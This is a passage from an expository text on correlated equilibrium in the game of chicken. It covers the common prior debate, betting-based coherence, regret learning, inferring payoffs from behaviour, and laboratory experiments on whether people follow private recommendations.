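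Nobody in this account needs to randomise. Each driver knows what she will do, and the probabilities describe the other driver's uncertainty about it. If YY, YD, DY and DD have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, Row thinks Column will yield with probability 1/2 when Row yields and 3/4 when Row dares, and Column is never certain which of these Row believes. Under independent mixing, each driver always knows what the other expects of her, which Aumann finds unnatural as a general description of rational people.

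The theorem allows the observer to apply the obedience constraints without finding a device. But the theorem concerns the drivers' probabilities, while her film shows frequencies, so she must also assume that the drivers' prior matches how often things actually happen.

### The dispute over the common prior

Without a common prior, the observer can get the players' preferences badly wrong. Suppose Row is certain that Column will yield, and Column is certain that Row will. Both dare and they crash. Each is rational given their beliefs, and each can believe that the other will yield sensibly, because the other expects a dare. An observer who saw only crashes and applied the obedience constraints would conclude that h was not positive, and so that neither driver would gain by avoiding a crash. Different priors can also lead both players to expect to win, as in the bet on the horse race. In another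 example from Aumann, each expects to win 3 even though one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Aumann's main defence of the common prior is that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Differences in belief should therefore come from differences in information. He also contrasts probabilities with tastes, since people ask experts how likely something is, but it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. He adds that economists already assume common priors in most of their work on information, from auctions to insurance. This shows that the assumption is convenient but hardly that it is true. An early version of the article contained another argument, which Gilboa says Aumann removed because he had found a flaw in it.

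The best-known objection is that there may never have been a time before the players learned anything. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) considers two readings of the model. On one, the states only represent the players' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The prior then describes nothing real, and it is unclear what sharing one would mean. On the other, the players once actually had prior beliefs. Gul considers this reading distinctively non-Bayesian, partly because it requires players to have beliefs about their own future actions. Hédoin agrees that Aumann's defence is purely formal and suggests that players may instead converge because they reason in similar ways.

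One reply is to express the common prior as a condition on present beliefs, as Bonanno and Nehring (1996) do in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*. In chicken we can write down such a condition ourselves. Let Row's odds be the probability that Column yields divided by the probability that Column dares, as she sees it. If all four outcomes are possible, a common prior exists exactly when

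(Row's odds if she yields) / (Row's odds if she dares) = (Column's odds if he yields) / (Column's odds if he dares).

Under a common prior, both sides equal p(YY) × p(DD) / [p(YD) × p(DY)]. With the probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, each driver's odds are 1 after yielding and 3 after daring, so both sides are 1/3 and the condition holds. If Row keeps these beliefs but Column thinks Row is equally likely to yield or dare whatever Column does, the left side is still 1/3 but the right side is 1, so no common prior could have produced their beliefs.

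Because of this failure, an outsider can offer the drivers four bets that they consider fair. Each bet is cancelled if the driver concerned takes the other action.

| Bet | YY | YD | DY | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's, if she yields | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row's, if she dares | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Column's, if he yields | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Column's, if he dares | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total for the drivers | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

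The drivers together lose 0.5 to the outsider in every outcome. Even someone who doubts that a prior stage ever existed can see why such beliefs might be a problem.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* accepts that priors differ but disputes the view that anything can then happen. In our game, a small disagreement weakens the observer's inference only slightly. If Row follows the three cards but her q after hearing Y might be as low as 0.45 instead of 0.5, her yielding shows that r is at most 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, rather than at most 1.

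### What players' bets reveal

In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) base the theory on betting. They ask what an outsider could win from the players, and they derive the common prior instead of assuming it.

Suppose first that the payoffs are sums of money and that the drivers value each extra dollar equally. Before Row knows what she will do, she can safely promise to accept a small bet if she yields. She loses g if Column yields and wins h if Column dares. These stakes are the differences between her payoffs from yielding and from daring, so the bet is worth taking whenever yielding is the better choice. With our payoffs, she risks 1 to win 2. If she dares, she accepts the reverse bet, risking 2 to win 1. She can make both promises without saying what she believes about Column or which action she intends to take.

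An observer would learn far more from these promises than from obedience. The lowest ratio of winnings to losses that Row can safely accept on yielding is h/g. If she offered to risk 1.2 to win 2, she would expect a loss on some occasions when she had good reason to yield. An observer who knew that Row had offered the worst terms she could safely promise would therefore learn r exactly, even if Row then followed a fair coin. In practice Row might demand better terms. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, notes that an observer learns nothing from such bets about how a player's payoff depends on other people's actions when her own is fixed. Subtracting 5 from Row's payoff whenever Column yields would not change any of her bets.

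Nau and McCardle then let an outsider choose how much of each bet to enforce. They call an outcome jointly incoherent if the outsider can combine the bets so that she never loses money, and makes a profit if the players choose that outcome. In one example, Column is ordinary, with g = 1 and h = 2, and Row is hurried, with g = 3 and h = −1, so Row prefers to dare whatever Column does. The outsider enforces Row's bet on yielding and half of Column's bet on daring.

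| | YY | YD | DY | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's bet, if she yields | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of Column's bet, if he dares | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for the drivers | −3 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The outsider profits unless Row dares and Column yields. If Row yields, she has acted against her own interests, and if Column dares, he is counting on her to yield.

Joint incoherence also catches players who make no obvious mistake. Nau and McCardle use this game, taken from Bernheim:

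| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row might choose Top because she expects Right, and Column might choose Right because he expects Bottom. Row would choose Bottom if she expected Left, and Column would choose Left if he expected Top. This reasoning can repeat forever, so common knowledge of rationality alone does not exclude any of these four actions. But at each step, the player expects to outguess the other. If an outsider enforces one unit of every bet on the four actions, she wins 3 if both players each choose one of these actions and 1 if only one player does, and she breaks even only if they choose Middle and Centre.

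Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome avoids joint incoherence if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. The "if" direction follows from the obedience constraints. The expected value of each bet is the left-hand side of one of these constraints, so no bet has a negative expected value in a correlated equilibrium. If a combination of bets loses the players money in an outcome with positive probability, it must therefore win them money in another, and the outsider's profit is not safe. The converse follows from linear programming duality, which implies that either the outsider has a safe combination of bets or some correlated equilibrium gives the outcome positive probability.

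In ordinary chicken, every outcome can occur in the mixed equilibrium, so the outsider cannot safely profit from any of them. An observer who sees a single crash cannot conclude that anyone was irrational. The theorem does not determine how often crashes may happen, and it does not single out one correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle regard this as an advantage, since the players may never have worked out exact probabilities. If the players also had to state exact odds on each other's actions, those odds would have to come from a single correlated equilibrium.

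The players may have no reason to mind a loss that falls on them as a group. In the chain of outguessing, each player expects to profit from the bets, even though the outsider is certain to gain at their combined expense. Nau and McCardle treat avoiding such losses as a standard of mutual rationality, but a player who is confident in her own judgement might reject that standard for the same reason that she would reject a common prior.

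### Bets by risk-averse players

So far, an extra dollar has been worth the same to a driver however much she receives from the game. Nau shows that bets are harder to interpret when players are risk averse, meaning that an extra dollar matters more to them when they have less. A small bet then reflects the probability of each outcome multiplied by the player's marginal utility (the value to her of an extra dollar in that outcome). When these products are rescaled to add up to one, financial economists call them risk-neutral probabilities.

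Suppose the numbers in our original table are dollars, and Row's utility from x dollars is ln(1 + x). Her marginal utility is then 1/(1 + x). If she yields, she receives 6 when Column yields and 2 when Column dares, so an extra dollar is worth 1/7 to her in the first case and 1/3 in the second. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, she will bet as though Column yielded with probability (1/7)/(1/7 + 1/3) = 3/10. An observer who took her bets at face value would think q was 0.3 when it was 0.5.

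The same distortion affects the observer's estimate of r. In utility, g is now ln 8 − ln 7, or about 0.13, and h is ln 3, or about 1.10, so r is about 0.12. In money, however, Row's bet on yielding risks 0.93 to win 3.30, a ratio of 0.28, and her bet on daring wins 1.07 or loses 1.10, a ratio of 0.97. Both ratios would have been 1/2 for a risk-neutral driver. Because the two ratios differ, the observer can tell that something is wrong, but neither is close to the true r.

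Nau proves that the bets of risk-averse players are consistent with at least as many joint distributions as those of risk-neutral players facing the same sums of money, so the observer's predictions become less precise. The players may also want to bet with each other to reduce their risks, and those bets would change the game. Nau admits that people outside casinos and financial markets seldom describe their intentions through bets. He replies that theories which simply assume everyone knows the payoffs assume at least as much, and don't explain how anyone came to know them.

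### Regret

Repeated play can produce correlation with much less reasoning. Suppose that over ten days Row and Column behave as follows.

| Outcome | Days | Row's total payoff | Row's total if she had taken the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| YD | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| DY | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| DD | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 10 | 40 | 46 |

Row earned 40 in total. If Column had behaved in the same way, she would have earned 42 by always daring and 44 by always yielding. Her external regret is the larger gain over 40, averaged over the ten days, or (44 − 40)/10 = 0.4. Daring on the days when she yielded would have gained her 2, and yielding on the days when she dared would have gained her 4. Her swap regret is the average daily gain from making both replacements at once, or (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6.

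These comparisons are the obedience constraints in another form. Write f(YY) for the fraction of days on which both yielded, and so on. Row's regret per day for yielding rather than daring is

g × f(YY) − h × f(YD).

If this is zero or less, her constraint for Y holds with frequencies in place of probabilities. A history in which neither driver has swap regret is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and one in which neither has external regret is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two conditions coincide in chicken but not in Moulin and Vial's larger game. If the players in that game cycle through the three diagonal outcomes, the row player has no external regret, but he has swap regret of 2/3 per round because he would have done better playing Top whenever he played Bottom.

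Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, helps explain why one might care about the more demanding condition. He asks which rules for choosing acceptable joint distributions treat different games coherently. Suppose a mediator has two words for yielding, "yield" and "wait". If she picks between them by coin toss, the choice of word carries no information, and a sensible driver who would follow one should follow the other. If she says "wait" only when the other driver will also yield, a driver who hears it will dare. Correlated equilibrium requires drivers to follow both words only in the first case, while coarse correlated equilibrium requires it in both, which makes sense only if drivers commit in advance or ignore what they hear.

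Brandl combines the requirement about uninformative words with two others. A player should never take an action if another action is better whatever everyone else does. And if a joint distribution is acceptable in each of two games, it should be acceptable when the players are uncertain which of them they are playing. Only correlated equilibrium meets these three requirements together with some technical conditions. One of the technical conditions excludes Nash equilibrium, because it requires that mixtures of acceptable distributions also be acceptable.

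Players can reach correlated equilibrium by reducing regret, without a mediator or an agreement. In a 1997 article, Foster and Vohra considered players who make calibrated forecasts. A driver's forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the other driver yields on about 60 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 60 per cent chance of it. If she always chooses a best reply to her forecast, her choice on those days is also about the best reply to how the other driver behaved on average, so her regret shrinks towards zero. If all the players do this, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

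Hart and Mas-Colell found a simpler rule in 2000, which Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) describe in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*. A player usually repeats her last action, but switches to another with a probability proportional to her regret for not having used it instead. In the history above, Row's regret is 0.2 per day for yielding and 0.4 for daring. If the switching probability is her regret divided by 4, she will dare tomorrow with probability 0.05 if she yielded today, and yield tomorrow with probability 0.1 if she dared. She needs to know her own payoffs and Column's past actions, but not Column's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows such a rule, average play converges to the set of correlated equilibria in any finite game. Rules that eliminate only external regret lead to the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

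These theorems are about averages over a long time, so an observer who sees only part of the play can infer the wrong preferences. Friedman and colleagues simulated 20,000 rounds of another game from Moulin and Vial. From about round 2,000 to round 4,500, one simulated player kept choosing an action with a payoff of 100 when another would have given it 200. The first action had done better over the earlier rounds, and it took thousands more rounds for the player's regret to become positive. An observer who recorded only those rounds and assumed that the player was choosing a best reply would have ranked the two payoffs the wrong way round.

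### A laboratory test

Friedman and colleagues tested whether people's play would become correlated in this way without the explicit recommendations used in most experiments on the subject. They recruited 274 people for 24 online sessions. In the chicken sessions, each player earned 500 points if both yielded, 600 for daring against a player who yielded, 200 for yielding to a player who dared and 100 if both dared, so g and h were both 100 and r was 1. Each participant played eight paid sequences of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout a sequence.

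The researchers varied the information participants saw in two ways. In some sessions, participants saw little more than their own choices and payoffs, while in others they also saw their payoff table and their partner's actions and payoffs. The screen also showed one of two comparisons between actions. The counterfactual version showed how much a participant would have earned by taking the other action in the same rounds. The average version showed the average payoff from each action in the rounds when the participant used it.

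The table gives the frequencies over the last 30 rounds of each sequence. In the final column, we apply our obedience bounds to Row's behaviour, as an observer who did not know the payoffs might.

| Information and comparison | YY | YD | DY | DD | Pairs with payoffs possible in a correlated equilibrium | Row's r, assuming obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, counterfactual | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 57% | 0.2 to 6 |
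| Low, average | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 36% | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| High, counterfactual | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 17% | no value fits |
| High, average | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 28% | no value fits |

If pairs' payoffs had been spread evenly over everything the game allowed, 27 per cent would have fallen in the correlated-equilibrium region. Only the two low-information conditions clearly exceeded this share. In the first, most pairs settled into one of the pure equilibria, so correlated equilibrium predicted play correctly but added little to Nash equilibrium. The observer's interval for this condition contains the true value of 1 but is very wide. In the second, the overall pattern looks rather like the one the three cards produce, and the observer's interval is narrow but excludes the true value.

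The observer goes wrong because participants yielded together more often than their single-round payoffs would justify. Someone who sees what each action has earned on average may notice that yielding has earned nearly 500 and daring much less, without realising that daring would have earned 600 against a partner who was yielding. Participants with full information may also cooperate deliberately because they will meet the same partner again. In either case, an observer who assumes obedience will overestimate how much participants fear a crash relative to how much they want to win. When participants have full information, no value of r fits, so she can at least tell that something is wrong.

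The other game gave the theory more support. Each player had three actions, and both earned nothing on the three diagonal outcomes. Players would land on the diagonal a third of the time under the only Nash equilibrium, and never under the best symmetric correlated equilibrium. Pairs landed there in 15 to 22 per cent of rounds, depending on the condition. In the low-information condition with counterfactual comparisons, 43 per cent of pairs had payoffs in the correlated-equilibrium region, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

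In every condition but one, people were more likely to switch to an action when they had more reason to regret not using it. The exception was the game of chicken with full information and counterfactual comparisons, where mutual yielding was most common. Many people also responded to how much worse an alternative would have done, which Hart and Mas-Colell's rule ignores.

### Estimating values from low regret

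An observer can allow for imperfect learning by assuming only that a player's regret is small. In the ten-day history above, no positive r is consistent with zero regret. Row's yielding would require r to be at most 1/4, and her daring would require it to be at least 3/2. Suppose instead that her external regret may be as high as e times h per day. The bounds become

[f(DD) − e]/f(DY) ≤ r ≤ [f(YD) + e]/f(YY).

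At e = 0.2, r lies between 0.5 and 0.75. This range includes the true value of 1/2, because Row's actual regret was 0.4 and h is 2. The smallest e for which any value of r is possible is 1/6, which gives r = 2/3. Choosing the payoffs that minimize a player's apparent regret is a reasonable way to get a single estimate, but it can understate the player's regret and give the wrong payoffs, as it does here.

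Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos developed this approach for online advertising auctions in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015). Advertisers there bid repeatedly for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. Many use software to adjust their bids, and conditions change too often for an equilibrium to be a safe assumption. The observer wants to know v, the value of a click to an advertiser. She calculates how many more clicks the advertiser would have received from each fixed bid, and how much more they would have cost. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then for every fixed bid

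v × (extra clicks) − (extra cost) ≤ ε.

Suppose an advertiser paid $100 for 100 clicks. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a lower one 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $2 by the first comparison and at least $1.50 by the second. If regret could be as high as $5, the range would widen to between $1.25 and $2.25. Each possible bid adds one such linear inequality, so the pairs of click value v and regret ε that fit the data form a convex set, which is easy to compute. The observer does not need to know what the advertiser believed about its rivals.

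Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions. To get a single estimate for each advertiser, they chose the value that required the least regret relative to what the advertiser stood to gain. They estimated that advertisers bid, on average, about 60 per cent of what a click was worth to them, so an observer who took the bids as values would have greatly underestimated those values. The estimates assume that the advertisers had learned reasonably well and that the observer can work out what other bids would have achieved. An auction house can do this from its records, and someone filming a junction can do it too, provided that Column would have behaved the same way if Row had acted differently.

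## Experiments on whether people follow private recommendations

The bounds on r assume that people follow recommendations because doing so is in their interest, and that they expect others to follow too. A laboratory is a good place to test these assumptions because the experimenter sets the money payoffs, announces the device, and records both the recommendations and the choices. An observer who sees everything except the payoffs could try to infer them by assuming full trust, meaning that every participant knows the device's probabilities and expects the others to obey. If the payoffs she infers differ from those the experimenter paid, either her assumption is wrong or the participants care about something besides their own money.

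Such an observer could learn a lot from refusals. With the three cards, a driver who dares after hearing Y must have an r of at least 1, because q is 1/2. A driver who yields after hearing D is supposedly certain that the other will yield, so g cannot be positive, meaning she likes mutual yielding at least as much as winning. Real participants refuse both recommendations fairly often, even when winning pays more than mutual yielding.

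### Recommendations that pay and recommendations that do not

Duffy and Feltovich recruited 192 people, mostly students, to play chicken against changing opponents. A player earned 9 points for daring against someone who yielded, 7 if both yielded, 3 for yielding to someone who dared, and 0 if both dared. In money, g was 2, h was 3 and r was 2/3. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. The instructions gave the device's probabilities without advising anyone to follow its recommendations, and a quiz checked that participants knew they didn't have to.

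Each participant saw one of four devices, two of which were the three cards and the fair coin. The third, the "bad" device, had the same probabilities as our 3.6 device. It is a correlated equilibrium, but it gives each player only 4.8 points, compared with 5.4 from independent mixing. The fourth, the "very good" device, told both players to yield 80 per cent of the time and told exactly one to dare the rest of the time. If everyone had obeyed, each player would have earned 6.8 points, the most of any device. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield would expect 8 from daring and only 6.6 from yielding if the other obeyed.

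The table shows how often participants followed their recommendations. The last two columns give the gain in points from following a recommendation rather than disobeying it. The first of these assumes that everyone else followed theirs, and the second, which we calculated, assumes that the others followed each recommendation at the observed rate.

| Device | Obeyed "dare" | Obeyed "yield" | Gain from daring when told to: in theory / in practice | Gain from yielding when told to: in theory / in practice |
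|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards | 73.5% | 73.2% | 2.0 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Fair coin | 56.7% | 77.7% | 2.0 / 0.9 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| Bad device | 47.7% | 63.1% | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.4 |
| Very good device | 51.1% | 60.8% | 2.0 / 0.0 | −1.4 / 0.0 |

Someone who ignored the device and played the mixed equilibrium would obey 40 per cent of recommendations to dare and 60 per cent of recommendations to yield. Participants obeyed clearly more often than this with the three cards and the coin, where obeying was profitable. With the very good device, 60.8 per cent yielded when told to, which is close to the rate expected from someone ignoring the device. An observer who assumed full trust would nevertheless conclude from each of those choices that r was at most 1/8, less than a fifth of its value in money.

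Her mistake would be worse if she watched only the early rounds. Participants followed about three-quarters of recommendations to yield in the first five rounds of both the bad and the very good treatments, and the rate then fell to just over half. They seem to have deferred to the computer at first and stopped as they gained experience. Duffy and Feltovich acknowledge that the word "recommendation" may have encouraged some obedience.

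With the three cards, the observer would draw contradictory conclusions. About a quarter of the responses to "yield" would imply that r was at least 1, and about a quarter of the responses to "dare" would imply that g was zero or negative. But doubt that the other player would follow recommendations could explain both kinds of refusal. A participant with the monetary r of 2/3 would yield after being told to dare if she thought the other player was less than 60 per cent likely to yield. The actual likelihood was 73 per cent, so she would have to be somewhat too pessimistic. She would dare after being told to yield if she thought that others ignored half of their recommendations to dare.

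The observer would do better to discard the recommendations and use only the outcomes, as she did when the signal was hidden. This method requires participants to have accurate beliefs about how others play, but not to trust the device. If we average over the two players' roles, the outcomes under the three cards imply that r is between 0.48 and 1.03. The coin gives 0.40 to 0.87, and the rounds without recommendations give 0.64 to 0.72. All three ranges contain 2/3. No value of r fits the bad or the very good device exactly, but in both cases the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by less than 0.1.

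Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is hard to make people follow a correlated equilibrium that leaves them worse off than the Nash equilibria. Participants may have rejected the bad device for that reason, but a small doubt about whether others would obey could also have removed their incentive to follow it. A player told to dare would gain only a third of a point by obeying even if everyone else obeyed, and the others' actual behaviour eliminated this gain. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need a bad device that gives players more to gain by obeying.

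Habit also played some part. Participants repeated their previous decision to follow or ignore the recommendation 65 per cent of the time when their choice had been a best reply, and 61 per cent of the time when it had not. A longer record of success made people more likely to follow, but it explained little of the variation. An observer who treats each round as an independent decision will therefore overstate how much evidence she has about payoffs.

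### Doubts about the other player

An earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma (2007) tested the role of doubt more directly. According to Duffy and Feltovich, their game of chicken paid 48 for daring against a player who yielded, 39 if both yielded, 9 for yielding to a player who dared and 3 if both dared. This makes g = 9, h = 6 and r = 3/2. A quarter of the time, the device told both players to yield. Otherwise, it told one to dare and the other to yield. Participants followed roughly 80 per cent of recommendations in the basic version.

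This device draws YY, YD and DY in the proportions 1 : r : r, which gives it the highest expected payoff of any correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike. A player who is told to yield, and trusts the other to obey, thinks the other will yield with probability 2/5, so she expects 21 from either action. Any doubt about the other's obedience can therefore make daring the better choice. Suppose the others obey each recommendation 80 per cent of the time. The probability rises to 0.44, and she now expects 22.8 from daring and 22.2 from yielding. A payoff-maximising player who knew how others behaved would refuse to yield. An observer who assumed full trust would conclude from this refusal that her r was at least 3/2, although a player with an r of 1.4 would also refuse.

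Cason and Sharma also had participants play against computer programs that always followed recommendations. Participants then followed their own recommendations more often, perhaps because they no longer had to wonder what the opponent would do, or because no other person gained or lost from their choices. To separate these explanations, Cason and Sharma added a version in which other participants received the programs' earnings. People still followed the recommendations, which suggests that they had followed them less often against humans because they doubted their opponents, not because they were concerned about their opponents' earnings. The programs are designed to obey, so participants are justified in trusting them fully, and the observer has firmer grounds for using the obedience bounds.

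*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of device and gives further evidence of doubt. Its 96 participants played 20 rounds in groups of eight, randomly rematched within their groups. A player earned 17 for daring against a player who yielded, 14 for mutual yielding, 11 for yielding to a player who dared, and 2 for a crash, so g was 3, h was 9 and r was 1/3. Half the groups used the fair coin and half used the three cards. Either device would give each player an expected 14 if everyone obeyed.

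| Device | Obeyed "dare" | Obeyed "yield" | Cost of disobeying "dare" if others obey | Cost of disobeying "yield" if others obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (public) | 69.2% | 87.7% | 3 | 9 |
| Three cards (private) | 65.2% | 75.4% | 3 | 3 |

The higher obedience to "yield" under the coin makes sense, because disobeying it loses three times as many points. This was the only statistically significant difference between the devices. It is less clear why participants who used the cards obeyed "yield" more often than "dare", when disobeying either should have lost them 3 points. That difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Bone and colleagues suggest that yielding may have looked almost always better, since it sacrifices at most 3 points and can save 9.

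Doubt about whether the other player will yield is enough to produce such a gap. With these payoffs, daring is the better choice only if the other player yields at least 75 per cent of the time. With the cards, a player told to dare knows that the other has been told to yield, and participants obeyed that instruction 75.4 per cent of the time. Obeying "dare" therefore gained a player only about 0.05 points. With the coin it gained 1.5, because the others yielded more reliably. Consistent with this, obedience to "dare" fell from 70.5 per cent in the first ten rounds to 60.3 per cent in the last ten with the cards, but rose from 65.4 to 72.9 per cent with the coin.

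An observer who assumed full trust would conclude from the refusals to dare that many participants did not want to win. The refusals to yield would imply that r was at least 1 when the device was the cards, and that a player would be at least as happy to earn 2 as 11 when it was the coin. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here than in some other experiments, because the instructions explained plainly why obeying paid if the other player obeyed, and participants had to answer a set of questions correctly before starting.

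### Unequal payoffs

Being told to yield may also seem unfair. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied this with a model in which a player loses α points of utility for every point she earns less than the other player. In our original game, a driver who yields to one who dares gets 2 and falls 5 behind, so her payoff becomes 2 − 5α. If α is 0.2, h drops from 2 to 1 and r rises from 1/2 to 1. With any larger α, she would dare after a Y recommendation from the three cards, even if she fully trusted the other driver.

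The observer would then be right that r was above 1 in utility terms, but wrong to conclude that this driver cared less than others about the crash itself or would gain more money by winning. The driver dislikes finishing 5 points behind. A traffic engineer might respond by making crashes more costly, when compensating drivers who yield would be better.

Anbarcı and colleagues had 288 participants play in groups of four. Each person played one of six games for nine rounds without recommendations, nine with them, and nine in which one player in each pair could choose whether to have them. If exactly one player dared, that player earned the larger amount in the table and the other earned the smaller. If both chose the same action, they earned nothing. A fair coin decided which player the recommendations would advise to dare.

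The second and third columns show obedience in the rounds where everyone received recommendations. The last two columns give two conditions under which a player should not yield.

| Earnings from daring / yielding | Obeyed "dare" | Obeyed "yield" | Refuse if fewer than this share of others obey "dare" | Refuse if α is above this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 / 1 | 91.7% | 40.7% | 92.9% | 0.08 |
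| 10 / 1 | 87.0% | 46.8% | 90.9% | 0.11 |
| 7 / 1 | 91.2% | 57.9% | 87.5% | 0.17 |
| 10 / 4 | 94.4% | 67.1% | 71.4% | 0.67 |
| 13 / 7 | 87.0% | 78.7% | 65.0% | 1.17 |
| 10 / 7 | 91.7% | 84.3% | 58.8% | 2.33 |

Participants were much less willing to yield when the payoffs were very unequal or when refusing cost little. Anbarcı and colleagues' model predicts this, and they take it as evidence that some people would rather both players got nothing than accept a small share. Their model assumes that selfish players are sure the others will obey. If selfish players could doubt this, they would also refuse more often in the same games. Both explanations rank the six games in the same order, because both cut-offs depend only on the ratio between the two earnings.

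In the first two games, the selfish explanation doesn't require mistaken beliefs. With earnings of 10 and 1, for example, 13 per cent of players told to dare yielded instead, so a player told to yield could expect 1.3 from daring and 0.87 from yielding. If she dared, she might have noticed that some opponents yield, but an observer who assumed that she fully trusted her opponent to follow the recommendation would conclude that she placed no value on avoiding a crash.

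The final nine rounds favour the fairness explanation somewhat more. When a player had asked for recommendations in the 10 / 1 game, 98 per cent of those told to dare did so. Yielding when told to yield paid more on average than daring, but half of those told to yield still refused. Either they disliked the unequal split or they doubted the other players more than those players' behaviour justified. An experiment with obedient computer opponents could help separate these explanations, as long as other people received the computers' earnings, so that the split remained unequal.

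People may object to unequal outcomes before they know which side they will be on. Georgalos et al. (2020), in *Nash Versus Coarse Correlation*, asked people whether they would commit to a device that improved on the Nash outcome before hearing what it recommended, and participants generally declined. Anbarcı and colleagues report that people may have declined because they dislike recommendations with unfair outcomes, even when the draw itself is fair. If so, an observer who interpreted these refusals using the money payoffs would wrongly conclude that participants expected to earn less under the device.

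### What a message means

A participant can also trust that a device is honest without knowing how others will interpret its signals. In theory, any set of signals can be replaced with recommended actions without changing how people play. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested a simple case of this with 214 students in Hong Kong. Each player in a pair chose X or Y. If both chose X, the first earned 9 and the second 3, and if both chose Y, these amounts were reversed. They earned nothing if their choices differed. Choosing one's own favourite counts as daring and choosing the other player's counts as yielding, so g was 9, h was 3 and r was 3.

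Before each of 60 rounds, a computer announced one of two equally likely messages, the same one to both players. Some participants saw X or Y, others saw @ or #, and a third set received no message. The experimenters avoided the word "recommendation" and never suggested that the announcement might help. Most participants met randomly chosen opponents within groups of six, while the rest kept the same partner.

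| Message | Pairs that made the same choice, random opponents | Pairs that made the same choice, fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| @ or # | 58.0% | 91.5% |
| None | 54.8% | 86.9% |

With random opponents, the letters helped a great deal and the symbols hardly at all. Only five of the nine groups that saw symbols had settled on a shared meaning by the last ten rounds. Three took @ to mean X, and two took it to mean Y. Suppose an observer assumes that @ means X but watches a group that takes it to mean Y. Each time the players see @, they choose Y. She thinks that each is confident the other will choose X, so she concludes that they would rather earn nothing than make the same choice. She gets the signs of both g and h wrong, although the players coordinate well.

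The results with letters also suggest limits to the unfairness explanation. By our calculation from the outcomes, participants with random opponents chose the other player's favourite 91 to 93 per cent of the time when the announcement called for it. Their earnings were as unequal as 3 to 1, yet they yielded far more reliably than Anbarcı and colleagues' participants did with earnings of 10 and 4, perhaps because they had many more rounds in which to learn that others would follow. Whatever the reason, a dislike of inequality does not produce a fixed rate of refusal that an observer could correct for. The high obedience also shows that a device can work without being called a source of recommendations.

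Players who kept the same partner had less need of a device. Two of the eight pairs that saw symbols ignored them and took turns instead, so they made the same choice in at least 95 per cent of rounds. In one of these pairs, both players chose X after about half of the @ announcements and Y after the other half. If an observer believed that each player could tell from @ what the other would do, she would have to conclude that they were indifferent between earning something and earning nothing. Two of the nine pairs that saw letters also ignored them, and kept to one player's favourite for long periods. The two players' money payoffs were symmetric, although an observer might infer from their choices that this player had the stronger preference.

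People can fail to follow recommendations even without a conflict of interest. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) ran an online experiment with 2,600 people who were uncertain how much they would gain from different actions. The recommendations revealed only part of the relevant information and aimed to maximise the group's welfare. They did no better than giving participants full information, even when each person's interests matched the group's, because participants did not follow them often enough. Participants followed them even less often when their interests conflicted with the group's. An observer who assumed that participants fully trusted the recommendations would infer a conflict of interest in both cases, even though there was none in the first.

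### When people design the device

In the experiments so far, participants had to both understand the device and guess what another person would do. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, removed the need to guess by making participants the mediators. They chose the probabilities of recommendations for pairs of computer players, who obeyed only if this maximised their expected payoffs. A participant earned money only if the computer players followed every recommendation, and the amount rose with the worse-off player's average payoff. Each participant had five attempts at each of five games, including two versions of chicken.

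In the two games of chicken, 93 and 96 per cent of participants found a correlated equilibrium, but only 18 and 30 per cent found the best one. In a game like the one with letters and symbols, 79 per cent found the best device, a coin toss between the two equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37 per cent found the best device, which always recommends that both players defect. Many participants kept recommending cooperation, which the computer players would never accept.

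Most people can find recommendations that are worth obeying in chicken, at least with several attempts and predictable players. This makes it less likely that people in other experiments refused recommendations purely because they couldn't understand the incentives. The evidence is only indirect, because a designer who succeeds on the fifth attempt might not have understood an unfamiliar device at first sight.

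The designers' mistakes matter to an observer trying to infer the players' payoffs from the choice of device. Anufriev and colleagues found that participants' final designs for chicken tended to recommend mutual yielding less often than they could have. In a game like ours, an observer who assumed that such a mediator had found the best device would overestimate r, as in the earlier case of the mediator who preferred the three cards.

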